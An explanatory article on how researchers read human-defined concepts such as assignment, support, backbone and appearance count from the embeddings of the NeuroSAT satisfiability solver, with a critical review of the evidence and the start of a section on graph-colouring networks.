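# Human-readable concepts inside neural networks that solve logic and combinatorial problems

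## The problems, the networks and the idea of a concept

Researchers have trained neural networks to solve problems in logic and combinatorics, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, colouring a graph so that neighbouring vertices have different colours, finding a large group of vertices that all connect to one another, or planning a short route through a set of cities. Such a network, here called a solver, keeps its working state in lists of numbers called embeddings, one list for each item in the problem. The numbers come from training, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for, so a person can't tell what they mean just by reading them. Some researchers therefore look for patterns in the embeddings that match a quantity a person could define without mentioning the network. A quantity that a network is said to represent in this way is a concept, and the human name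 for the pattern is its label.

Most of the vocabulary comes from one problem, Boolean satisfiability, and from one solver, NeuroSAT.

### Satisfiability

The task in a satisfiability (SAT) problem is to assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that the formula is true (a satisfying assignment), or to establish that no such assignment exists. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true if any of them is true. The formula joins clauses with "and", so it is true only if every clause is true. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

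Engineers translate hardware verification, scheduling and planning problems into SAT and run conventional search programs on them. These programs can solve some formulas with millions of variables but fail on others with a few hundred. SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into it. No known method is fast on all formulas. Algorithms published in October 2026 disproved a long-standing conjecture about how slow 3-SAT must be, but Majdoddin (2026) calculated in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that they are faster than older methods only on astronomically large formulas.

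The difficulty of a random formula depends mainly on its density *c*, the number of clauses *m* divided by the number of variables *n*. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. A given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight possible settings of its three variables fails. The expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. When *c* exceeds about 5.19, this number approaches zero as *n* grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens at a lower density, because below 5.19 a few formulas with very many solutions can keep the average high while most formulas have none.

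As *n* grows, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable drops from nearly one to nearly zero across an ever narrower band of densities. Carenini and then OpenAI proved in 2026 that, for each clause length, this band settles at one fixed density, which had long been an open question for 3-SAT. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) recounts this history. The proof does not give the threshold's value. A heuristic calculation from statistical physics puts it near 4.267 for 3-SAT. The proved lower bound is only 3.52, and *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves the upper bound. Papers on neural solvers usually use 4.26. The drop is less sharp in small formulas, and with 10 to 40 variables it falls somewhere between densities 4 and 6.

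Researchers who want satisfiable formulas at any density use planted instances. They choose an assignment first and then draw only clauses that it makes true.

### Local search and four quantities

WalkSAT, a classical heuristic from the 1990s, starts with a random assignment of values to all the variables and repairs it step by step. At each step, it picks a false clause at random and flips the value of a random variable in that clause. It stops when all clauses are true or when it reaches a step limit. Reaching the limit does not prove that the problem has no solution.

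A small formula with four variables and four clauses (density 1) shows what such a search has to keep track of:

1. (x or not-y or not-z)
2. (x or y or w)
3. (not-x or y or not-w)
4. (not-y or z or w)

A variable supports a clause when it alone makes the clause true, and its support is the number of clauses it supports. When all four variables are true, clause 1 holds only because of x, as not-y and not-z are both false, and clause 3 holds only because of y. Clauses 2 and 4 each have at least two true literals, so no variable supports them. This gives x and y support 1, and z and w support 0.

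| Variable | Appears as itself | Appears negated | Appearance count | Majority vote | Support, all true | In the backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 3 | true | 1 | no |
| y | 2 | 2 | 4 | true (tie) | 1 | no |
| z | 1 | 1 | 2 | true (tie) | 0 | no |
| w | 2 | 1 | 3 | true | 0 | no |

A variable's appearance count is the number of clauses that contain it, negated or not. Majority vote sets a variable to true if it appears unnegated at least as often as negated, and to false otherwise. This rule maximizes the number of true literals across all clauses, and heuristics often start from it. It is not guaranteed to satisfy a formula, but on this one it gives the satisfying assignment above.

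The backbone consists of the variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. This formula has eight satisfying assignments, because each of its four clauses rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments and no assignment breaks two clauses. Its backbone is empty, because one of the eight sets x, y and z to false and w to true, and another sets x, y and z to true and w to false. A variable can therefore have support without belonging to the backbone. Every backbone variable, however, has support of at least 1 under every satisfying assignment, because otherwise flipping it would give a satisfying assignment in which it has the opposite value.

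Gamarnik calls backbone variables "frozen" and gives a neat account of why they matter: one extra clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when all the variables in that clause are frozen at the values that make it false. (In his paper the "support of a clause" is just the set of its variables, which has nothing to do with support as defined here.)

Support is useful to a search because it counts the clauses that flipping a variable would break. If every variable in the example starts out false, only clause 2 is false, so WalkSAT must flip x, y or w. Both x and w have support 0, and flipping either one solves the formula. But y has support 1, because not-y is the only true literal in clause 4, so flipping y repairs clause 2 but breaks clause 4. Some versions of WalkSAT therefore prefer the variable with the least support.

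Support also works as a rough measure of confidence. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Learning in the Wild* that if a variable supports many clauses but has the wrong value, correcting it makes all those clauses false until other variables change too. Many other values are then probably wrong as well, which is unlikely close to a solution. The measure is not very informative unless the formula is reasonably dense. At density *c*, a variable appears in 3*c* clauses on average and, under a random assignment, supports about one in eight of them, so average support exceeds 1 only when *c* exceeds 8/3.

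### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built NeuroSAT to test whether a network could learn to search for solutions from training data that contained none. NeuroSAT works by message passing, updating each item's embedding in rounds based on the embeddings of its neighbours in a graph.

The graph has one node for every literal and one for every clause. An edge joins a literal to each clause that contains it, and a separate kind of edge joins each literal to its negation. The worked formula gives eight literal nodes, four clause nodes, twelve edges between them and four links between opposites. Every node holds an embedding of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same embedding, and all clauses start with another. One round then goes as follows:

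1. A small network turns each literal's embedding into a message, also a list of 128 numbers. For each clause, NeuroSAT adds up the messages from its literals.
2. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, combines this sum with the clause's memory and produces the new clause embedding.
3. A second small network turns the new clause embeddings into messages, and NeuroSAT adds up, for each literal, the messages from the clauses that contain it.
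4. A second LSTM combines three things into the new literal embedding: this sum, the literal's own memory, and the current embedding of the opposite literal. The last of these comes from an operation called Flip, which swaps the row for x with the row for not-x.

After the last round, another small network reduces each literal's embedding to one number, its "vote". The average vote determines whether the network answers satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Every round uses the same weights, one set for all literals and another for all clauses, so the trained network accepts formulas of any size and can run for any number of rounds. Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses, or swapping x with not-x throughout the formula does not change the answer.

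In the worked formula, all literals start with the same embedding. Each of the four clauses contains three literals, so the clauses also get identical embeddings in round one. The literals then differ only in how many clauses contain them. After round one, x, y, not-y and w (two clauses each) share one embedding, and not-x, z, not-z and not-w (one clause each) share another. In round two the clauses get different embeddings, because they contain different mixtures of these two groups. Clause 2 has three literals from the two-clause group and clause 3 has only one, which is enough to separate y from not-y. Information spreads through the graph in this way, one step per round.

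Selsam and colleagues trained the network on pairs of formulas. To make each pair, they added random clauses, averaging a little over four literals, until a conventional program reported that the formula was unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause, which made the formula satisfiable again. The two formulas differ in only one literal out of about a thousand, so the network could not tell them apart by crude statistics. The only label for each formula was whether it was satisfiable, and the network never saw a solution. Training used millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, at 26 rounds each.

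NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. The literals' votes may explain the difference. On a satisfiable formula, nearly all literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable" for some rounds, then almost all switch within a few rounds to a strong "satisfiable" vote and stay there. On an unsatisfiable formula, this switch almost never happens. Selsam and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the network searches for a solution and changes its answer when it finds one.

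The network's solutions can be decoded from its literal embeddings, which made it possible to check them. The decoding procedure groups the embeddings into two clusters, then divides the variables into two sets by comparing how close x and not-x lie to each cluster centre. It then tries both ways of setting one set to true and the other to false. This produced a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas, close to the 73% that the network had classified correctly. The votes alone were less reliable for finding the solution than the full embeddings.

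NeuroSAT could solve larger problems when it ran for longer. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, the number used in training, and 25% in four times as many. Selsam and colleagues also encoded graph colouring, clique, dominating set and vertex cover problems on ten-vertex graphs as SAT formulas. NeuroSAT had not trained on such problems, yet it solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable cases in 512 rounds. Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing algorithm for SAT, solved none of them on its own. These results are evidence that NeuroSAT generalises, but conventional programs solve such small formulas easily, so they are little evidence that it is a strong solver.

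The procedure a network learns depends on its training data as much as on its design, which limits how far one can generalise from one experiment. In a last experiment, the same architecture was trained on a set of formulas in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of a few small contradictions. It reached 100% accuracy by recognising the contradictions and showed no sign of searching for solutions.

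Selsam and colleagues called NeuroSAT "vastly less reliable than the state-of-the-art" and saw no obvious way it could beat conventional programs. Later work mostly uses networks to advise those programs on which variable to try next, and the gains in 2026 are large on generated formulas and slight on competition ones. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network derived from NeuroSAT's design. It cut the number of dead ends that the conventional program CaDiCaL ran into by 42% on the type of formula NeuroSAT was trained on. On the 400 problems in each SAT Competition from 2023 to 2025, it solved zero, two and three more than CaDiCaL alone, respectively.

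### Principal components

NeuroSAT represents each literal as an embedding of 128 numbers, too many to inspect directly. The usual approach is principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the embeddings vary most.

Each embedding is a point in a space with 128 axes. Once the mean of all the points has been subtracted from each one, their covariance matrix is a 128-by-128 table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average product of the *i*-th and *j*-th coordinates. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the points spread out the most, which is the covariance matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to PC1. An embedding's PC1 value is its position along the PC1 direction. Each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is its direction's share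 of the total variance.

In a made-up case with two numbers per literal, x is (4, 2), not-x is (−4, −2), y is (2, 1) and not-y is (−2, −1). All four points lie on one line, so PC1 runs along that line and accounts for all of the variance. The PC1 values are about 4.5, −4.5, 2.2 and −2.2, and these four numbers keep all the information in the original eight. Someone might guess that the sign gives the truth value and the size gives some kind of strength.

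Both guesses would need checking against the formula. Principal component analysis fixes each component only up to its sign, so it does not determine which side means "true". It also ranks directions by variance alone, and a direction with little variance may affect the network's answer more than one with a lot.

Selsam and colleagues plotted the first two principal components for single runs. The literals set to true and those set to false were mixed together until the votes suddenly switched, when they split into two groups. Shoham and colleagues wanted directions that hold for a whole class of formulas, because they saw a concept as belonging to a distribution of problems, as "beak" belongs to pictures of birds in general rather than to any one picture. They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on every formula in a dataset, computed a covariance matrix for each formula at each round, averaged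 the matrices, and took the two leading eigenvectors of the average. They used these components to argue that NeuroSAT represents support, among other things.

### Concepts that depend on the current solution

Anyone can point to a beak in a picture before the network has run, but much of what a solver might represent is not present in the formula in that way. Shoham and colleagues list some quantities that a SAT algorithm could compute: the number of variables that appear only once, the number of clauses that are currently false, and, for each variable, the number of clauses that flipping it would break. The formula alone determines the first. The other two also depend on the current assignment, which in a solver like NeuroSAT exists only in the embeddings and changes from round to round.

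The worked formula shows the difference. Flipping w to false in the all-true assignment leaves the formula satisfied. The appearance counts, the majority vote and the (empty) backbone depend only on the clauses, so they don't change. Support does change, even for y and z, which keep their values. Not-w is now true in clause 3, so y no longer supports that clause, and y's support drops to 0. Clause 4 now depends on z alone, so z's support rises to 1.

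A claim about support is harder to check than a claim about appearance counts because support depends on the current assignment. A researcher has to extract that assignment from the embeddings with some read-out rule, compute each variable's support from the assignment and the formula, and then compare the result with the embeddings. If the read-out rule gets the assignment wrong, the computed support is also wrong, and the quality of the match may reflect the rule as much as the network.

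### What counts as a concept

Shoham and colleagues take their definition of a concept from a study of the chess program AlphaZero. A concept must be useful, meaning that it contains knowledge that helps to solve the task. It must be teachable, meaning that another algorithm or a person can learn it and use it on the task. It must also be minimal, with redundant information removed.

These conditions determine whether a piece of knowledge is worth naming, but not whether the network relies on it. A label such as "support" can stand for any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

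The weakest claim is that some rule can compute the quantity from the embedding with good accuracy. This may be true for trivial reasons. As the trace of the worked formula showed, a literal's embedding after round one of NeuroSAT can depend only on the number of clauses the literal appears in. An untrained network with random weights would generally encode that number too. Message passing produces it by adding up messages, so finding it in a trained network does not show that training put it there for a purpose.

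A different claim is that the quantity helps to solve the problem. Evidence for this can come from a system unrelated to the network under study, such as WalkSAT running faster when given the quantity. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) describe a case in which a quantity helps, but a network that guides search effectively does not seem to use it. They trained one network to predict which variables belong to the backbone and used its predictions to guide a conventional SAT solver, Glucose. On satisfiable random formulas with 300 variables, this beat their proposed method, in which a network learned to weight the variables with Glucose's search effort as its only feedback. The proposed method won on larger formulas and on unsatisfiable ones. Information about the backbone can therefore help, yet the weights that the proposed method learned had no clear relation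 to backbone membership.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the quantity, so that its answer depends on it in the way the label implies. Even a tight correlation cannot establish this, because two quantities inside a network can rise and fall together while only one affects the output. The direct test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the embedding in the middle of a run, for instance so that a variable with high support appears to have none, lets the remaining rounds proceed, and checks whether the network now treats that variable as safe to flip. None of the three conditions in the definition requires this test, so a quantity could be useful, teachable and minimal without affecting how the network that inspired it reaches its answer.

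## Reading concepts from the main directions of a SAT solver's embeddings

Shoham and colleagues started with a trained NeuroSAT model and a list of quantities long used to design SAT heuristics. They plotted literals and clauses along PC1 and PC2, coloured the points by each quantity in turn, and kept as labels the quantities whose colours separated well into different regions. This gave them five labels: assignment, support, backbone, majority vote and appearance count.

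Their preprint dates from December 2024. *Publications*, by Vilenchik, one of the five authors, lists a 2026 journal version in *Information Sciences* with a new title, "Concept learning for algorithmic reasoning". The numbers below come from the preprint.

### The formulas and the two directions

All the 3-SAT formulas were satisfiable, because the aim was to study how NeuroSAT finds solutions. Nearly all had 500 to 2,000 variables. The sparse set contains 2,800 random formulas with densities from 0.5 to 1.6. The dense set contains 2,000 random formulas with densities from 3.75 to 4.25, just below the satisfiability threshold. The planted set contains 3,500 planted instances with densities from 4.5 to 15.5. (The preprint also gives 100 formulas for every combination of size and density, which would make 9,200 planted instances, so one of these figures must be wrong.) Loosely and tightly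 constrained formulas call for different search strategies, so Shoham and colleagues expected different concepts to matter in each set.

They describe NeuroSAT's training data as random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, but Selsam and colleagues trained it on formulas with clauses of mixed length and at most 40 variables. All three sets differ from that data in both clause length and number of variables. Any pattern that appears in them still holds after a large change of conditions, which counts in its favour.

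Each run lasted 500 rounds because 26 were too few for the harder formulas. Written out, the averaged covariance matrix for a dataset *D* is

S_D = (1 / (500 × |D|)) × Σᵢ Σ_F S_{F,i}

where |D| is the number of formulas and S_{F,i} is the covariance matrix of the embeddings for formula *F* at round *i*. Literals and clauses have separate matrices. PC1 accounts for about 90% of the variance and PC2 for about 8%, which leaves about 2% for the other 126 directions. Shoham and colleagues repeated the measurements with versions of PC1 and PC2 that kept only 16 of the 128 entries, and most of the results barely changed.

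The average gives every round the same weight. By round 30 at the latest, all five patterns are in place, and from then on fewer than two variables change value per round. So 470 of the 500 matrices for each formula describe a network that has almost settled. Before round 30, the network flips tens of variables per round and gets much closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues say they cannot explain what guides it during those rounds. PC1 and PC2 probably describe the early rounds less well than the later ones.

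### Assignment

After 500 rounds, a literal and its negation usually have PC1 values of opposite sign and about the same PC2 value. Shoham and colleagues therefore read a positive PC1 value as true and a negative one as false. If x and not-x have PC1 values of the same sign, they call it a contradiction and set the literal with the larger PC1 value to true.

Contradictions affected 7.3% of variables in the sparse set, 3.2% in the dense set and 2.0% in the planted set, averaged over all rounds and formulas. If the two signs were independent, they would agree about half the time. The sparse rate is higher because many variables in sparse formulas appear only negated or only unnegated. The missing literal is in no clause, so it receives no messages from clauses and its embedding can end up on either side.

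This label has the best evidence of the five because the assignment can be checked against the formula. At density 3.75, a formula with 1,500 variables has 5,625 clauses, and a random assignment leaves about 700 of them false. The signs of PC1 after round 500 gave an assignment that satisfied every clause for all the random formulas up to density 3.8 and for all the planted ones. The success rate was 67% at density 4.0, 48% at 4.1, 58% at 4.2 and 43% at 4.25. Chance can't produce such assignments, so the PC1 signs must encode the solution when the network has one.

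This is compatible with the earlier plots by Selsam and colleagues, in which true and false literals stayed mixed together until the votes suddenly switched. Those plots coloured each literal by its value in the final solution, whereas the signs of PC1 give the network's current assignment, which can be consistent at round 12 and still be wrong about many variables.

Other networks show the same separation. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the same type of formula as NeuroSAT, but used 50,000 formulas instead of NeuroSAT's millions. Three of these networks learned only to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Clustering their embeddings still gave a satisfying assignment for 52% to 59% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables.

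### Support

The evidence for support comes from both clauses and literals. For clauses, Shoham and colleagues coloured each point by the number of true literals in the clause. Clauses with exactly one true literal, the ones that some variable supports, tended to have positive PC1 values. The share was 61% in the sparse set, 89% in the dense set and 97% in the planted set.

These percentages cover only the clauses that some variable supports. A direction that put every clause on the positive side would score 100%, so judging the direction also requires the share of the other clauses that have positive PC1 values. The preprint does not report that share, though the groups look separate in its plot for one density and size. Its account of the clauses also omits those with no true literal, although a search such as WalkSAT picks the variables it flips from these false clauses.

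If clause embeddings do mark these clauses, message passing can turn the marks into a count for each literal, because NeuroSAT adds up the messages from all the clauses that contain a literal. When a literal is true, it is the only true literal in every marked clause that contains it, so the number of those clauses equals its support. In the worked formula with all variables true, clauses 1 and 3 have exactly one true literal. The literal x appears in clauses 1 and 2, so its count is 1, and w appears in clauses 2 and 4, so its count is 0. Both counts match the variable's support. For a false literal, the count instead covers clauses that other variables support. For example, not-x appears in clause 3, which y supports.

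For literals, Shoham and colleagues found that support grows as PC1 moves away from zero in either direction. They chose a range of distances from zero for each level of support and counted how many cases fell inside it. They repeated this for two kinds of failed run on dense formulas. In a near miss, the final assignment differed from a satisfying one in about 1% of the variables, and in a far-off run it differed in more than 10%.

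| Support | Sparse: range of PC1 distance | Sparse: share in range | Dense: range of PC1 distance | Dense, solved | Dense, near miss | Dense, far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 94% | 0 to 1.5 | 81% | unclear | unclear |
| 1 | 2.1 to 3.3 | 80% | 1.6 to 2.8 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 86% | 2.4 to 3.0 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 3.0 to 3.7 | 80% | 2.6 to 3.2 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

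Two cells are unclear because the preprint's main text and its appendix give the same two percentages in opposite order.

The range for support 0 barely touches the others, but the ranges for 1, 2 and 3 overlap heavily. For example, a variable in a dense formula at a distance of 2.7 falls inside all three. A high percentage in the bottom row therefore does not mean that a support of exactly 3 can be identified from the embedding. PC1 separates variables with no support from those with some. Shoham and colleagues also think the network distinguishes low support from high but does not keep track of the exact number.

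Shoham and colleagues used the sign of PC1 to get an assignment, computed support from that assignment, and then compared the support with the size of PC1. Using PC1 twice matters little on a solved formula, because the assignment satisfies every clause and support under it is a fact about the formula. Earlier rounds and failed runs lack that outside check. Running the procedure on an untrained network with random weights would show how much agreement the procedure creates by itself, but the preprint reports no such baseline.

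Planted instances can avoid the problem. When the density is high enough, a planted instance usually has only one satisfying assignment, which the researcher knows in advance. Support can then be computed from the formula and the planted assignment, without using the embeddings. NeuroSAT solved all the planted instances, so the 97% for clauses in that set is less open to this objection. The preprint gives PC1 ranges for literals only in the sparse and dense sets.

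The measurements also do not rule out that PC1 follows the number of clauses a variable makes true, whether or not another variable makes them true as well. When the planted assignment makes one literal in a clause true, the other two literals have four equally likely combinations of truth values, and both are false in only one. A variable therefore supports about a quarter of the clauses it makes true, and the two counts have a correlation of about 0.5 across variables. If PC1 followed the larger count, it would still tend to rise with support. Shoham and colleagues did not compare variables that make equally many clauses true but have different support, which could separate the two explanations.

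The researchers did find that after round 30, NeuroSAT changes only literals whose PC1 lies between −2 and 2, and that variables with less support flip more often. They turned this pattern into a rule for WalkSAT and a textbook version of the network. The first finding is weak evidence that the network uses support to determine which variables to flip. A variable flips when its PC1 value changes sign, and a value that changes gradually must come close to zero before crossing it. Flips would therefore start near zero for almost any quantity the network updated in small steps. The link between flips and support is more informative, though it is still a correlation.

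### Failed runs

In the table, PC1 values match support less well the further a run ends from a solution. For support 1, the share in range falls from 76% in solved runs to 60% in near misses and 43% in far-off runs. For support 2 and 3, the shares each fall by about 30 percentage points from solved to far-off runs. In failed runs, some variables with high support have PC1 values in the range for low support, and the network has trouble setting these variables correctly. Shoham and colleagues present this trend as evidence that support is necessary to how NeuroSAT works.

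The gradient also has other explanations. The ranges are the ones that fit the solved runs, so if all PC1 values in failed runs were 20% smaller, for example, many variables would fall outside their ranges even though variables with more support still had larger values. Such a change of scale would not affect a rank correlation. The preprint mentions rank correlation as a step that researchers could automate, but gives no coefficient.

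Shoham and colleagues note that the match with appearance count, like the match with support, is poorer in failed runs. Appearance count depends only on the formula, so a bad assignment can't change it. The poorer match suggests that the embeddings in failed runs are noisier in general, and this noise may also weaken the match with support.

Even a decline that affected support alone would not show what causes the failures. The network may fail because it represents support badly, or the match may be poor because the assignment is wrong. The formula may also cause both problems, since the failures are concentrated at the densities closest to the threshold.

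### Majority vote and appearance count

After one round, the assignment that Shoham and colleagues read from PC1 was identical to the majority vote in all three datasets (average difference 0.0). They conclude that NeuroSAT starts from the same assignment as many hand-written heuristics.

The exact agreement follows almost entirely from the design of the network. As the trace of the worked formula showed, a literal's embedding after round one depends only on how many clauses contain it, so its PC1 value is some function of that number. Suppose that this function rises steadily. Then x has a larger PC1 value than not-x exactly when x appears in more clauses, and the rule for resolving contradictions sets x to true. That is the majority vote. (When x and not-x appear equally often, their embeddings are identical, and only the rule for breaking ties decides.)

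If the function fell steadily instead, the same reading would give the opposite of the majority vote. So training may have determined only whether the function rises or falls, which makes the 100% agreement much less surprising than it sounds. The direction is still somewhat informative, because the side of PC1 that means "true" is the side where the true literals lie in the final solution. Literals that appear more often start out on that side, which is a sensible place for a search to begin.

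The literals form an arch when plotted on PC1 and PC2, and variables with different appearance counts lie along different curves within it. Shoham and colleagues fitted a curve to the variables with each count, then checked how many variables lay closest to the curve for their own count. They put counts of 3 to 5 in one group and counts of 6 or more in another, because the network does not separate high counts clearly. The table covers only solved runs.

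| Appearance count | Sparse | Dense | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 77% | 49% | 86% |
| 3 to 5 | 85% | 65% | 88% |
| 6 or more | 85% | 76% | 96% |

The curves lie close together, so Shoham and colleagues regard even 50% as meaningful. How informative a cell is depends on how many variables it contains, and variables with low counts are very rare in the dense and planted sets. At density 4.1, a variable appears in 12.3 clauses on average. Appearance counts in random formulas closely follow a Poisson distribution, so about 98% of these variables appear six times or more, and only about 6 in 100,000 appear once. The 96% for planted variables that appear once must rest on roughly a dozen variables in the whole set. Similarly, the preprint's plot of the arch at density 4.1 shows only variables with two, four or six appearances, which is about 40 of the 1,500 in a typical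 formula. Only the sparse set provides a broad test of the low counts.

The arch could be a by-product of message passing, since an untrained network would generally encode appearance counts too. It's impossible to tell how much of the pattern comes from training without comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

### The two backbone experiments

Shoham and colleagues treat the backbone as a concept built on support. They could not study it in their dense set, because earlier theoretical work indicates that such random formulas have no backbone shared by all their solutions. The solutions instead form clusters, and each cluster may have its own frozen variables and values. The researchers therefore studied the backbone in the strict sense on planted instances with density 15 and on a public collection of formulas.

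In the first experiment, Shoham and colleagues took a planted instance with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses and used a known heuristic to find its backbone. They picked three backbone variables at random and added one clause that their backbone values make false, which made the formula unsatisfiable. In NeuroSAT's embeddings, the three variables moved into the region of PC1 that otherwise corresponds to support 0, and so did literals from clauses that these variables support. When the added clause contained three variables from outside the backbone, the formula stayed satisfiable and the plot looked normal. The researchers "eyeballed 100 plots" with densities between 9 and 16 and saw the same pattern each time.

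This is a true experiment, since they changed the formula and observed how the embeddings responded. It shows that NeuroSAT can locate a conflict that involves 1 clause in 15,001. It doesn't show that the network had already marked the three variables as backbone variables. They are also the variables of a clause that the planted assignment makes false, and a search that doesn't use backbones would focus on them too, as WalkSAT does by design.

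The comparison with variables outside the backbone also has a weakness. In a planted instance with density 15, a variable's average support is 15 × 3/7, or about 6.4. The chance that a variable has no support is about 1 in 600, so a formula with 1,000 variables has on average fewer than two such variables. Variables outside the backbone are rare at this density, and most of them probably have little or no support, so the two groups differ in support as well as in backbone membership. The judgement was also made by eye, by people who knew which variables they had picked, with no measurement of how far the variables moved or how often other variables moved with them.

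The second experiment used random formulas from SATLIB, a library of benchmark problems, with 100 variables and densities near the threshold. Their backbones contain 30, 50, 70 or 90 variables. Shoham and colleagues identified the backbone variables with an exact solver and ran NeuroSAT on 800 formulas of each type. At least one backbone variable ended with a PC1 value between −2 and 2 in every formula the network failed to solve, and none did in the formulas it solved.

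The result for solved formulas is a strong test of the support label. A backbone variable always has support of at least 1 under a satisfying assignment, so if PC1 tracks support, backbone variables should stay out of the zone for support 0. They did, on a kind of formula that NeuroSAT had never trained on. But the prediction follows from support and the definition of a backbone, so it would hold even if the network represented nothing about backbones as such. Testing the backbone label separately would require comparing backbone variables with non-backbone variables that have the same support.

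The result for failed formulas is weaker than it sounds, because a formula with many backbone variables could have one in the zone by chance. If each backbone variable had an independent 5% chance of landing there, a formula with 30 of them would have at least one in the zone 79% of the time, and a formula with 90 would 99% of the time. The limits of the zone are also uncertain. In solved runs on the dense set, variables with support 0 lay within 1.5 of zero and those with support 1 lay between 1.6 and 2.8, so the wider zone used in the backbone test should include some variables with support.

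### Variance and the choice of names

PC1 and PC2 are the directions with the most variance, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for a network's output. *Representation biases* (2025) illustrates this with a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both mattered equally for the output, but in the last internal layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one.

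*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested directly whether a network used such features. For each feature, the researchers computed the difference between the network's internal patterns with and without it. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference flipped the network's answer. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one, consistent with its smaller share of the variance. So a direction with little variance can completely control an output.

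In NeuroSAT, the remaining 2% of the variance could therefore hold something the network needs. PC1 alone may not produce the network's answer. If x and not-x lie at opposite positions on PC1, the average PC1 value over all literals is close to zero for every formula, solved or not. The answer is an average of literal votes, so it can't come from a simple weighted sum of PC1 values. The vote network is nonlinear and could respond to the distance from zero on PC1, to PC2 or to any other direction. Selsam and colleagues found that the votes match the solution only by chance, when the vote network happens to preserve the two clusters. The study of the five labels does not connect either component to the votes.

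Shoham and colleagues write that they found the concepts manually, using expert knowledge to check well-known SAT quantities against the plots. They call the work a proof of concept. With this method, researchers can only recognise quantities they already know to check, which biases them towards concluding that a network has rediscovered human heuristics. If NeuroSAT tracked something that no SAT researcher had defined, the plots would show a pattern with no name, or one that roughly fitted the nearest known quantity.

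Mojžíšek and colleagues, who studied similar embeddings, argue instead that such networks do something very close to solving a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of making as many clauses true as possible. In a relaxation, variables can take values between true and false, which the solver improves gradually and rounds at the end. In one version, each variable becomes a vector, an extra vector stands for "true", and a variable counts as true if its vector points to the same side as the extra one. Reading an assignment from the sign of PC1 is much the same operation. As further evidence, the number of false clauses fell steeply in the early rounds on formulas of every size they tested, although the network in that test was trained on solutions.

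The two descriptions are closely related. Let each variable have a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), with 1 − x as the value of not-x. Each clause contributes the product of one minus the value of each of its literals, and *E* is the sum of these products. When all values are 0 or 1, *E* is the number of false clauses. For clause 1 of the worked formula, the product is (1 − x) × y × z. When every variable is 1, lowering x slightly raises this product at a rate of 1 and leaves the other three products at zero. The slope of *E* with respect to x therefore has size 1, which is the support of x. The same calculation gives 1 for y and 0 for z and w, which also match their support.

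This holds for every satisfying assignment of every formula. A network that reduced *E* step by step would therefore be working with support once it reached a solution, even if no part of it counted supported clauses. The two quantities differ only before then, while some clauses are false or some values lie between 0 and 1. Only measurements from those early rounds could tell the two descriptions apart, and those rounds contribute least to the averaged matrix used to compute PC1 and PC2.

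## The same inspection applied to graph colouring and maximum clique

If support is a natural by-product of searching for a solution, it should also appear in networks that solve problems other than SAT. Some of the NeuroSAT researchers have since inspected networks for graph colouring and maximum clique in the same way. They found support again in graph colouring, but in maximum clique they found a simpler concept, the number of neighbours each vertex has.

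### Support in a colouring

A 3-colouring gives each vertex of a graph one of three colours. An edge between two vertices of the same colour is a conflict, and a colouring without conflicts is legal. Deciding whether a graph has a legal 3-colouring is NP-complete, like SAT. Large random graphs stop having legal 3-colourings when vertices average about 4.69 neighbours, or about 2.35 edges per vertex, since each edge joins two vertices.

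*From Black Box to Algorithmic Insight* (Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik, 2025) takes its definition of support from a colouring algorithm that Alon and Kahale published in 1994. A vertex's support in a given colouring is the smaller of its neighbour counts in the other two colours.

Suppose a blue vertex has eight neighbours, none of them blue. With four red and four green neighbours, it has support 4, because changing it to red or green would create four conflicts. With seven red and one green, it has support 1, because turning it green would create only one. If all eight are red, it has support 0 and can turn green without conflict. As in SAT, support works as a measure of confidence. If a vertex with support 4 has the wrong colour, at least four of its neighbours must be wrong too.

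### GNN-GCP

The network in this study is GNN-GCP, which Lemos, Prates and colleagues (2019) modelled on NeuroSAT in *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*. It passes messages along the graph's edges and adds a node for each colour, linked to every vertex. Each vertex and colour has an embedding of 64 numbers. All vertices start with the same embedding, and each colour starts with a random one. In each of 32 rounds, an LSTM updates every vertex from the sum of its neighbours' messages and the sum of the colours' messages. The vertices then vote on whether the given number of colours is enough, and the average vote gives the network's answer.

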